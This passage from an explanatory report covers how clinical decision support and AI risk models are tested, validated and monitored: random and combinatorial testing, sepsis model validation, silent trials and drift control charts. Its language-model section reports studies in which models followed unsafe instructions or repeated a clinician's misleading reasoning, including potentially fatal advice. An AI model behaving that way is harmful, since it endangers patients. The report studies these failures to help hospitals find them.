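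*Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes this case and eight others in which software ignored how a patient takes a drug. One of the paper's authors found the varenicline fault only after seeing a Facebook advertisement for the spray and checking the list. Clinicians' comments revealed three of the other faults, all of them alerts that fired when they shouldn't have. One alert called for blood tests for patients who used cyclosporine only as eye drops, and a user dismissed it with the comment "cyclosporine is eye drops!"

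Unnecessary alerts are noticed sooner than missing ones because they interrupt somebody who knows they are wrong. When a necessary alert fails to appear, the physician sees an ordinary screen and has no reason to suspect a fault. This makes user complaints a poor way to find missing alerts, but some hospitals look for them in statistics on how often each alert fires.

Even a visible failure may not convince the people who could repair it. *Data-based program management of system-wide IV smart pump integration* describes a health system where nurses reported that orders no longer filled in the flow rate on their infusion pumps. Recent software upgrades were the cause, but questions about them made no progress until pump data showed more than 900 failures in two weeks, compared with 80 to 90 in the previous two months.

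### How many random cases miss a rare failure

The faults described so far were shallow, and a single well-chosen test would have exposed most of them. Deep failures are hard to find even with a very large number of test cases.

Let p be the probability that one randomly generated case triggers a violation. The case misses the violation with probability 1 − p. If the cases are independent, the probability that all N of them miss it is

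(1 − p)^N

To see the effect of interaction depth, suppose each patient fact has four possible values, such as four age bands or four levels of kidney function, and the test generator picks each value with equal chance. If a violation needs one particular value of each of k facts, a random case triggers it with probability p = (1/4)^k. The table shows the chance that 1,000 random cases all miss the violation, and the number of cases needed for a 95% chance of finding it. The last row is for a violation that needs one exact sequence of five events, each of six possible types, so p = (1/6)^5.

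| Violation needs | p | Chance that 1,000 cases miss it | Cases for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 conditions | 1 in 16 | Practically zero | 47 |
| 4 conditions | 1 in 256 | 2% | About 770 |
| 6 conditions | 1 in 4,096 | 78% | About 12,300 |
| 8 conditions | 1 in 65,536 | 98% | About 196,000 |
| 5 events in exact order | 1 in 7,776 | 88% | About 23,300 |

A thousand cases are a thorough test for failures that require up to four conditions. When a failure requires six, the same test will probably produce a false-safe verdict, meaning a report that the property holds when the software can violate it.

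Random testing is less likely to produce the right combination of conditions when the test patients resemble a real clinic's patients than when the conditions have equal chances. For the gout rule, suppose that 1 patient in 200 has an acute flare, 1 in 10 cannot tolerate colchicine, 1 in 20 has diabetes too poorly controlled for steroids, half are under 65, four in five have healthy kidneys, and 1 in 50 takes warfarin. Multiplying these invented frequencies gives about one patient in five million, although real conditions are not independent of one another. A large health system could still see such a patient eventually, but a sample of 1,000 almost certainly would not include one.

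Some long sequences are easier to find at random, because many combinations of events can cause the same violation. The clean-up routine closed a food need after three encounters that left it unchanged, whatever else happened in them. Suppose one of six equally likely event types records the need and four others leave it unchanged. A random sequence of four events then triggers the failure with probability 1/6 × (4/6)³, or about 5%, and a thousand such sequences would be practically certain to find it. But even a million tests would miss this failure if each ended after one visit.

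### What a clean result allows

The same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate after a test with no failures. If the true rate is p, then n cases all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this probability to 0.05 and solving for p gives the upper limit at the usual 95% confidence level. For small p, the limit is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

After 1,000 test cases with no failures, the failure rate could still be about 0.3%. In a hospital that writes 500,000 medication orders a year, that would be 1,500 failures. The six-condition violation in the table, at 0.024%, is far below that 0.3% limit.

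Published tests are often much smaller than this. *Benchmarking publicly accessible large language models for English-language patient-facing acute pancreatitis information* scored 24 answers from each of five models. The raters judged none of GPT-5.4 Thinking's answers to be a safety risk. By the rule of three, its true rate of risky answers could still be as high as 12.5%, or one in eight (the exact calculation gives 11.7%). Three other models gave one risky answer each, but a difference of one answer in 24 is much too small to rank them below GPT-5.4 Thinking.

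The rule also assumes that the cases are independent and come from the same population as future cases. Ten variants of one invented patient provide less evidence than ten different patients. If no test patient takes warfarin, finding no failures puts no limit on how often the AI could fail for patients who do.

### Choosing cases deliberately

An experienced tester would object that testers don't have to choose cases at random. A pharmacist worried about warfarin will enter a patient on warfarin first and find a missing warning in one attempt, even if such patients are rare.

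Good targeted cases often come from past mistakes. In *Longitudinal study of the manifestations and mechanisms of technology-related prescribing errors*, pharmacists re-entered real erroneous orders from a children's hospital in a test copy of its prescribing system, five years after the system was introduced, to see whether decision support now guarded against the errors. Clinicians can also supply cases from experience. In *Testing the Decision Support Tool for Responsible Pain Management*, the developers of a tool that adjusts pain treatment to a patient's opioid risk first tried numerous scenarios themselves, then gave written cases to 3 outside testers and later to 21 clinicians from several professions.

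Targeted testing works well for hazards that someone has thought of. For the gout rule, a careful tester would probably write two cases. The first checks that the guard blocks naproxen for a patient who takes warfarin. The second checks that the new rule recommends naproxen for a patient who has gout and meets the four remaining conditions. Both tests pass. The fault appears only in a patient who fits both cases, and the tester has little reason to create one because each rule already has its own test. Such conflicts occur in practice. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists conflicting dependencies between alerts among the causes of malfunction.

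Combinatorial test design relies less on the tester's imagination. The tester picks a small set of patients in which every pair of values, or every triple, occurs at least once. Six conditions with four values each give 4,096 possible patients and 1,280 triples of values, because there are 20 ways to choose three conditions and 64 ways to fill them in. Each patient covers 20 triples, so covering them all takes at least 64 patients, and a known mathematical construction does this with exactly 64. Covering all pairs takes about 20 patients.

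Sixty-four cases are enough to expose any fault that depends on up to three of these conditions. But they include only a quarter of the possible combinations of four values, and 64 of the 4,096 combinations of six. They therefore have a 1.6% chance of including the one patient who triggers the gout fault. A thousand random cases would have a 22% chance, but that takes about 16 times as many tests.

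With only six conditions, the tester could run all 4,096 possible patients. Real software depends on many more conditions. Twenty conditions with four values each allow about 1.1 trillion different patients, far too many to run. A computer can still cover every combination of values for any six of the twenty conditions, because 100,000 random patients would almost certainly include them all. Each additional condition in the combination multiplies the number of patients needed by four or a little more, so combinations of ten would take tens of millions of patients.

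By this calculation, random testing can reach a depth of six if the hospital can run very large batches. Most prepared tests are not run in such large batches. The Leapfrog test, for example, usually takes two or three hours because a person enters each order by hand.

A large batch also needs expected answers, and no panel of clinicians will write 100,000 of them. A safety property partly solves this problem because a program can check every case against a single rule, such as "The software never recommends naproxen to a patient on warfarin." No such rule exists for deciding which of several acceptable drugs suits a patient best. Basit and colleagues also mention earlier systems that automatically generated test cases for every decision path a clinical guideline permits. If the guideline omits warfarin, however, none of those paths will test for it.

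### Language models

A rule gives the same answer every time it receives the same facts, so a test case needs to be run only once until something changes. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it may answer the same question safely one time and dangerously the next.

A study led by researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York health system, tested 20 models on 601 cases in which an instruction conflicted with a patient's safety. It appeared in *Communications Medicine* in September 2026, and Market Business News reported the details. Each model had to choose between safe and potentially harmful actions, and the models chose a harmful action in 16.6% of runs. When the researchers added a short reminder to verify or escalate unsafe requests, the share fell to 10.1%, and 19 of the 20 models improved.

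The team also repeated cases ten times under the same conditions. In 80.4% of these sets of ten answers, all the answers fell into the same category. In the rest, the category varied, and some sets included both safe and harmful answers. The 80.4% measures consistency rather than safety, since a model that makes the same harmful choice ten times also counts as consistent.

These figures come from multiple-choice cases with deliberately unsafe instructions, and the researchers state that the figures are not estimates of risk in deployed systems. Although repeated runs produced more than 10 million outputs, 501 of the 601 cases were variants of 50 templates. The study therefore measures precisely how models respond to those templates, but it covers far fewer clinical situations than the number of outputs suggests.

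Variation between runs makes rare failures even harder to find. Suppose a model gives harmful advice to a certain kind of patient in one run out of ten. A single test of such a patient has a 90% chance of missing the failure, and ten tests have a 35% chance of all missing it. If the failure also requires four conditions that coincide in only 1 in 256 random cases, the chance that a random case exposes it falls from 1 in 256 to 1 in 2,560 because it appears in only one run out of ten. The chance that 1,000 random cases all miss it rises from 2% to 68%.

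One remedy is to run the model several times in daily use and keep only the recommendations that appear in most runs. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested this filter on 21 models that had received misleading reasoning from a clinician. The filter reduced the number of harmful next steps that the models repeated. For 10 of the models, it would have removed every recommendation that could lead to death. The other 11 each repeated at least one such recommendation in more than half of their runs, so the filter would have kept it.

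A hospital also has to test the model together with its instructions, as the effect of the reminders shows. In *Safety-Oriented Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Risk-Based Management*, a study of advice on abnormal cervical screening results, all three models did better with a package of guideline-based instructions. A vendor that rewrites the instructions therefore changes the product, even if the model stays the same, and the hospital should rerun its test suite. This takes a lot of work when the answers are free text, because somebody has to grade every answer again. Wu and colleagues point out that manual review cannot keep up with the release of new models.

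Tests that ask a model only one question can miss errors that depend on how a conversation develops. *When conviction outpaces evidence* tested three models on fictional adults who wondered whether they had attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The researchers wrote 24 scenarios and continued each in two ways over five turns. In one version the user supplied more clinical evidence, and in the other the user only became more convinced of having ADHD. The models went beyond the evidence in 9.6% of responses in the first version and 22.2% in the second.

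Prepared cases can still reveal serious problems before many patients encounter them. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes a separate evaluation of ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool, done within weeks of its launch. The tool failed to direct users to emergency care in a significant number of serious cases, and the researchers had serious concerns about its safeguards for people in a suicidal crisis.

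A high average score is much weaker evidence that such failures are absent. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) cites a trial of a language model in 16 Kenyan primary care clinics. The model's advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases, but harmful recommendations appeared in 7.8% of encounters. Most proposed unsuitable drugs or omitted an important possible diagnosis. Clinicians at least partly followed the harmful advice in 59% of those encounters, although follow-up found no patient harmed as a result.

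## Validating risk models on past records and in silent trials

A single prepared case can expose a faulty alert, but it is little help in judging a risk score. If a model puts a patient's risk of sepsis at 20% and the patient stays well, the model may still be right, because four in five such patients should stay well. Testing a risk score therefore takes many real patients whose outcomes the hospital already knows.

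### How local validation works

To test whether a sepsis score works on a hospital's own patients, an analyst chooses a cohort, such as every adult admitted last year, and an outcome label, a rule for deciding from the records who had sepsis. One common label, Sepsis-3, requires signs of a suspected infection (a culture and antibiotics) and worsening organ function at about the same time. The analyst also decides which scores count, since a score calculated after sepsis began predicts nothing, and sets a threshold, the score at which the software would alert someone.

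Each patient then falls into one of four groups. These counts are invented:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reaches the threshold | 300 | 1,200 | 1,500 |
| Score stays below it | 200 | 8,300 | 8,500 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The usual measures follow from the counts:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: share of sepsis patients whom the model flags | 300 / 500 | 60% |
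| Specificity: share of other patients whom it does not flag | 8,300 / 9,500 | 87% |
| Positive predictive value: share of flagged patients who have sepsis | 300 / 1,500 | 20% |
| Negative predictive value: share of unflagged patients who do not | 8,300 / 8,500 | 98% |
| Alerts per true case | 1,500 / 300 | 5 |

The 98% is only three percentage points above the 95% that a tool that never alerted anyone would score on the same measure, because only 5% of these patients had sepsis.

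All these results change with the threshold, but the AUROC, the "area under the curve" that the maker of the unplanned-care model relied on, does not. Suppose two patients with sepsis score 70 and 30, and three without it score 50, 20 and 10. That makes six pairs of one patient with sepsis and one without. The patient with sepsis scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

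The AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk, so dividing every score by ten would leave it unchanged. Calibration measures whether predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs. If a model gives 500 patients a 60% risk of sepsis and only 160 of them (32%) develop it, the model is badly calibrated, even if it ranks them well.

The label can matter as much as the model. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a study in which 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. A model that alerts three hours before the patient meets that definition would therefore alert four hours after these clinicians would, on average, have started treatment.

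### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, which sells record software to many American hospitals, released its sepsis model in 2018. The model gives each inpatient a score from 0 to 100 several times an hour. Epic developed and validated it on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company reported AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

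*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested a widely used sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays, or 7%. The model's AUROC was 0.63. With an alert threshold of 6, it flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis.

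The study also compared the alerts with what clinicians were already doing. The model flagged 843 patients with sepsis, but only 183 of them had not received antibiotics in time, so an alert would have added little for the other 660.

Epic replied that a higher threshold, with fewer false alarms, would suit physicians and nurses better. A higher threshold would mean fewer alerts, but it would also lower the sensitivity, which was only 33%, and it could not change the AUROC. The disagreement over how to define sepsis is more substantial. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients.

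Other hospitals got similar results on average. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies and calculated an AUROC of 0.65. But almost all the variation between sites reflected real differences rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to any one hospital. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across nine hospitals, the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once, which are the hospitals that most need a good warning.

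### Predictions made after clinicians suspect sepsis

Suppose a physician sees a feverish, confused patient and orders antibiotics. The original Epic model used antibiotics as an input, so the patient's score rises. Two hours later, laboratory results show failing kidneys, and the patient meets the definition of sepsis. In a validation, the model appears to have predicted sepsis two hours ahead, although its score rose because of the physician's order, a problem researchers call label leakage.

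Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much difference it made. They evaluated the original model three times on 77,582 stays at the same Michigan hospital, using the model's highest score for each stay up to a cut-off that they moved earlier each time.

| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Flagged patients with sepsis |
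|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An analyst would call the model good based on the first row but useless based on the last. The last row is closest to the situation where an alert could tell a clinician something new. In 85% of the sepsis stays, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria.

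The drop to 0.47 may not come entirely from leakage, because an earlier cut-off also leaves the model with less data about each patient, as Kamran and colleagues acknowledge. Epic defended the model in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* by saying that several organisations had published evidence that it improved patients' outcomes. Even late alerts could improve outcomes, since a reminder may speed up treatment that a physician has only begun to consider. But showing that they do requires a study of treatment and outcomes, not just a high AUROC.

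### The revised model

In 2022 Epic released a new version, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems. The new version outperformed the original at every site, with AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92. These fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians first showed signs of suspecting sepsis. Leakage therefore seems to be a much smaller problem in the new version.

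The alert threshold needed to catch 60% of cases differed greatly between sites. It was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught far fewer cases. All four sites had first adjusted the model to their own patients, so the results may not apply to a hospital that skips this step.

The choice of cohort also affected the reported sensitivity. The model cannot give reliable scores in the first hour of care without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour before a blood count was available. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. The 60% sensitivity applies to the remaining 70%, so the model gave advance warning for only about 42% of all the hospital's sepsis cases. Clinicians may have needed less warning for patients who arrived very ill, but a buyer who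 reads "60%" would not expect the lower figure.

### Counting stays or counting predictions

The AUROCs above treat each hospital stay as one unit, but the revised model produces a new score every 15 minutes, or 480 over five days. Suppose a patient triggers false alarms on Monday and Tuesday, then develops sepsis on Friday, shortly after a third alert. A stay-level analysis counts this as one success. In a prediction-level analysis, each score is judged by whether sepsis followed within a set time, such as eight hours. That gives one correct alert and two false ones, which is closer to what the nurses experienced.

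*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports results by stay and by prediction for 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals. The AUROC was 0.86 by stay and 0.62 by prediction. There were 6 false alerts for every true one by stay, and 24 by prediction.

For patients with sepsis, the stay-level method used each patient's highest score in the eight hours before onset, so any earlier false alarms did not count. For everyone else, it used the highest score of the whole stay. Most of those stays were short, with a median of 4.7 hours compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis, which left little time for a false alarm.

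Many hospitals mute repeated alerts to reduce the burden on staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this by silencing each patient's alerts for eight hours after the first, the AUROC fell to 0.53. Patients who later developed sepsis often had early false alarms, and each one could silence the correct alert that followed.

At the four health systems in the larger study, the prediction-level AUROC was higher, at 0.75 to 0.85 over a 12-hour horizon. The Boston hospitals used the version without local adjustment, and Tuttle and colleagues calculated the AUROC separately for each hour since admission before averaging. Both choices probably lowered the Boston figure. The alert burdens in the two studies were more similar. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis in the next 12 hours. Counting an alert as correct if sepsis developed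 at any later point in the stay reduced the number to between 4 and 8.

Using the highest score per stay doesn't always raise a model's AUROC. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) applied a different sepsis model to 40,132 intensive care stays in Berlin. The researchers followed patients without sepsis for longer than patients with it, so those without sepsis had more chances of a high score by luck. When the researchers compared the two groups over similar lengths of time, the AUROC rose by 0.08. Two published AUROCs are therefore hard to compare unless both studies state which scores they used and how long they followed each group.

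### Silent trials

Past records are more complete than live data because late laboratory results have arrived by the time an analyst extracts them. A silent trial, also called shadow mode, runs the model on data as they come in. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* lists what this adds to a test on old records: whether the inputs arrive reliably, how much is missing, how long the model takes, and whether the number of alerts is practical. A silent trial revealed, for example, that the stroke alert overlooked "as needed" orders.

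*The silent trial* describes a larger drop in performance. A pediatric team's model for predicting obstructive hydronephrosis, a kidney swollen by blocked urine flow, had an AUROC of 0.90, but in the silent trial this fell to 0.50, no better than chance. The team found that the infants' ages and the balance between left and right kidneys had changed. The images also came in a new format, which testing on the old images could not have revealed. After corrections, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent-trial patients.

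Hiding the output also keeps it from influencing the outcome label. A visible sepsis alert may prompt a physician to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the Sepsis-3 definition, so the alert can appear correct because of the orders it prompted. Wong, Currey and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts for patient care and could not switch them off, so the study ran with the new model's alerts on. They thought the effect on the labels was unlikely to be large, because recorded sepsis rates did not change.

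In England, a silent trial can supply evidence for the safety documents an adopting organisation must write. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports that an NHS team ran its software in shadow mode, reviewed the outputs afterwards, and used the findings to prepare a DCB0160 safety case.

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* identified 75 relevant studies among 891 articles. Most reported technical measures, but few checked the model's outputs against what was clinically true of the patients. Without that check, a hospital can't tell how many of the model's alerts were right. *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) introduced CANAIRI, a project that is now drafting guidance for silent trials. McCradden would like the trials to become mandatory,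 according to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

Even a thorough silent trial cannot show what happens when people see the output. *High Time for Pathology AI* points out that such a trial cannot establish whether software saves pathologists time or changes their decisions. A silent trial also cannot show whether a nurse who has dismissed twenty false alarms will read the next one. Evidence from live use is still limited. In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) searched for studies of clinical AI after development and included only 18, not all of them from live use. The direct evidence from live systems came mainly from radiology and high-income countries.

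### Cost in place of need

A model can pass all these tests and still predict the wrong thing if its label isn't what the organisation cares about. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex health needs. The algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care, and did so about equally well for Black and white patients. But Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

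Suppose two hypothetical patients have equally severe diabetes and heart failure. One sees specialists regularly, at a cost of $12,000 a year, while the other has no car, misses appointments and costs $4,000. A model that predicted cost perfectly would put the second patient far down the list for help. In the United States, less money is spent on the care of Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients have less access to care, so these errors mostly affected them. The researchers estimated that correcting the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those chosen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

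Validation against costs could not have exposed the problem, because the algorithm did predict costs. The researchers found it by comparing the scores with a second label, the number of chronic conditions each patient had. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* (Bielick, Awwad and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that a model that uses health-care use as a proxy for severity of illness will underestimate the needs of people who have trouble getting care.

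Basu and colleagues trained the Medicaid recommender mainly to reduce emergency visits and hospital stays, then tested it on the records of 318 patients. Nobody had followed its recommendations, so they used another model to estimate what would have happened if they had been followed. The estimated share of patients with an acute event fell from 58% to 46%, but the uncertainty was wide, with a plausible reduction of anywhere from 2.2 to 21.8 percentage points.

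The recommendations themselves were very different from what care teams had done:

| Type of help | Care teams | Recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health support | 34% | 4% |
| Housing assistance | 10% | 3% |
| Food assistance | 9% | 1% |
| Substance use support | Under 0.1% | 26% |

In the study population, 27% had unstable housing and 23% lacked reliable access to food. Basu and colleagues say mental health support fell because the recommender often identified substance use behind a patient's anxiety or depression. They may be right, and in their chart reviews they also found cases where the recommender linked food insecurity to diabetes. But people can be hungry for months without going to an emergency department, and a validation that counts acute events would class them as doing well.

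### Predicting suicide

Models of suicide risk undoubtedly predict the right outcome, but suicide is so rare that they are difficult to validate. *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits Using Electronic Health Records* (Simon, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) used records of almost 20 million visits. For visits to mental health specialists, its model predicted death by suicide within 90 days with an AUROC of 0.86. The highest-scoring 5% of visits accounted for 48% of the deaths. Yet only 0.26% of the patients in that top 5% died by suicide within 90 days, or about 1 in 385.

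Low base rates cause this even when a model discriminates well. In the invented sepsis table, a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 87% gave five alerts per true case. If 300 of a million patients will die by suicide in the next 90 days, a model with the same rates flags 180 of them and about 126,000 other patients, or roughly 700 alerts for each patient correctly flagged.

A more recent evaluation also found that most alerts were false. Spittal and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, pooled 53 studies and calculated positive predictive values of 6% to 17%, based on how common suicide and self-harm were in the studies' samples. The values would be lower in a general outpatient clinic, where these outcomes are rarer.

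Whether so many false alarms are acceptable depends on what the clinic does in response to an alert. Among the patients Simon and colleagues identified as the top 5% for risk, 5.4% attempted suicide within 90 days, or about 1 in 19. A clinic might gladly telephone 19 people to reach one who would attempt suicide, but it could not justify forcing 385 people into hospital because one might die. A validation report that gives only the AUROC leaves out the figures a clinic needs for this decision.

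A single clinic can hardly check such a model on its own patients. A clinic with 20,000 patients and the same death rate should expect six deaths in 90 days. If the model flagged three of them, its sensitivity would be 50%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 12% to 88%, so the result would fit both a poor model and an excellent one.

The three-month horizon also makes validation harder, because a silent trial has to continue for three months after the last score, and deaths outside the clinic may take longer to reach its records. A lot can happen to a patient in that time, including treatment that prevents the death the model predicted. A patient who came every week has about 13 scores in the 90 days before death, and an analyst who treats those scores as independent will count six such deaths as almost 80.

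### Rare combinations and repeated decisions

Passing a validation means only that a model performs well on average. Suppose a sepsis model misses every patient with one unusual combination of conditions, and these patients make up one in 1,000 sepsis cases. The four-system study included 7,401 encounters with sepsis, so about seven would come from this group. If the model caught 60% of all other cases, its overall sensitivity would be 59.94%. The confidence interval at Michigan alone ran from 57% to 62%, which is too wide to reveal a drop of 0.06 percentage points.

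Subgroup checks help find simpler failures. Tuttle and colleagues found that the AUROC was 0.75 in patients over 69, compared with 0.86 overall. But researchers usually divide patients by one characteristic at a time. Combining ten yes-or-no characteristics would produce 1,024 groups, and even the 7,401 encounters with sepsis would average only about seven per group. Bielick and colleagues accept that local validation may be statistically impossible for rare conditions. They suggest that similar institutions pool their data, or that hospitals limit the AI to common, well-tested cases and leave the rest to human judgement.

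Validating on more patients would still miss problems that arise from repeated decisions about one person. The Medicaid recommender chooses one kind of help at a time. Over four contacts, it might recommend substance use support, transport, help with diabetes and substance use support again to the same patient, with food assistance ranked second each time. Each choice may be the best way to prevent an emergency visit. If the patient stays out of hospital, this counts as a success in the validation, even though the patient has been short of food throughout.

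## Monitoring performance, drift and overrides in use

A validation or silent trial measures a model over a few months. After that, laboratories change their tests, hospitals buy new scanners, different patients arrive, and clinicians get used to the software. Monitoring is meant to show when these changes matter. Most American hospitals with predictive models report some monitoring after launch. The usual tool is a dashboard, a page of charts that updates automatically from the hospital's records.

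### What a dashboard measures

For a sepsis score, a dashboard might include these measures:

| Measure | Example | When the hospital knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Average lactate; share of patients without a blood count | Same day |
| Outputs | Share of patients who score above the threshold | Same day |
| Alert firings | Number of alerts on each ward | Same day |
| Responses | Override rate | Same day |
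| Outcomes | Share of flagged patients who develop sepsis | Days or weeks later |

Helsedirektoratet, Norway's health directorate, suggests similar measures for AI decision support. It adds that a hospital can test each new version on a fixed dataset and record where predictions differed from patients' outcomes.

Outcomes are the most informative measure, but they are the last to become available. In *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022) suggest monitoring an earlier outcome as a warning sign. For example, a hospital using a model that predicts 30-day survival can track how well the model predicts survival to day 5.

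Some kinds of drift are visible only in outcomes. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds. In covariate shift, the inputs change but their relationship to the outcome does not, as when a hospital starts to see older patients. In label shift, the outcome becomes more or less common, as flu does with the seasons. In concept drift, the same inputs come to indicate a different risk, perhaps because a new guideline has changed treatment, so charts of the inputs may show no change.

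### A control chart for drift

The number of flagged patients varies from day to day by chance, so the hospital needs a rule for when a rise is too large to ignore. Control charts, which factories have long used to monitor production, provide such rules. One common type, the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, adds up small deviations over time.

Suppose a sepsis score covers 100 patients a day and normally flags 15 of them. Each day the program takes the number of flagged patients, x, subtracts 17, and adds the result to a running total, S, that cannot fall below zero:

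S today = max(0, S yesterday + x − 17)

The 17 is the normal average of 15 flagged patients a day plus an allowance of 2, which keeps ordinary variation from building up in the total. The chart raises an alarm when the total exceeds 15. On day 4, the laboratory changes how it reports lactate, and the true average rises to 20 a day.

| Day | Patients flagged | Difference from 17 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
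| 1 | 14 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | 18 | +1 | 1 |
| 3 | 15 | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | 21 | +4 | 4 |
| 5 | 19 | +2 | 6 |
| 6 | 23 | +6 | 12 |
| 7 | 18 | +1 | 13 |
| 8 | 22 | +5 | 18 (alarm) |

The alarm comes on the fifth day of the change. A simpler chart that checks each day separately, with the usual limit of three standard deviations, would have raised no alarm, because no day reached the 26 flagged patients needed to trigger one.

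With these settings, the chart takes about six days on average to detect a rise to 20, and about four weeks to detect a rise to 17. If nothing has changed, it raises a false alarm about once every 18 months. Lowering the limit from 15 to 8 would cut the average delay for a rise to 20 to between three and four days, but false alarms would come about every two months. Even at the original limit, a dashboard with 40 such charts would produce a false alarm about every two weeks.

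Feng and colleagues simulated a similar chart for a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure, with one new patient arriving at each time point. At point 30, they changed the relationship between the inputs and later blood pressure, and the alarm came at point 35. They ran three charts, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, so the chance of at least one false alarm was about 14% if the charts were independent. Five patients is a very short delay, and smaller changes would take longer to detect. Feng and colleagues note that very few studies have tested continuous monitoring on real streams of medical data.

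An alarm shows that something changed but not why. In the lactate example, staff still have to find out whether patients are sicker or the laboratory's reports have changed. A control chart also cannot reveal a fault that was there from the start. The clean-up routine closed unmet food needs from its first night, so those closures are part of the normal rate.

### Testing for a loss of performance

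Dolin and colleagues complain that monitoring is often manual, sporadic and reactive. They cite a review in which only 9% of AI health-care tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after launch. They want hospitals to ask two separate questions, whether the data have changed and whether the model has got worse, and to answer each with a statistical test that has a known error rate. For performance, the test starts from the assumption that any loss is tolerable:

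H₀: M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ

M₀ is the model's performance before launch, M₁ is its performance now, and τ is the largest drop the hospital will accept. The hospital rejects the assumption only if its data would be unlikely were the assumption true.

This is sound, but it needs many confirmed outcomes. Suppose a sepsis model had a sensitivity of 60% at launch, and the hospital sees 100 sepsis cases a month. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 55%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the hospital needs about 600 cases. That takes six months, during which the model misses about 30 more patients than it would have at 60%. For a subgroup with a tenth of the cases, the same test takes five years. Dolin and colleagues acknowledge the shortage of outcome data and list developing tests that need fewer confirmed outcomes as an open problem.

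Whether monitoring detects a decline in performance also depends on the measure used. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model trained on emergency department data from 2016 and 2017 on records from the next six years. Its AUROC rose from 0.860 in training to an average of 0.875, but the average daily error in the number of beds it predicted rose from 0.04 to 7.42. Monitoring only the AUROC would have missed this increase in error.

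Retraining can correct this kind of drift. In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, the daily bed error of an unchanged model rose from 2.7 in 2019 to 10.6 in 2024, and its AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.799. A version retrained weekly had a bed error of 1.8 in 2024. Monthly retraining did almost as well over the whole period.

### Monitoring in radiology

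Radiology departments have unusually detailed guidance on monitoring. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026) tells British departments to list their AI devices and software versions, then monitor whether staff use the AI as intended, whether it processes all relevant images promptly, and whether its findings are accurate.

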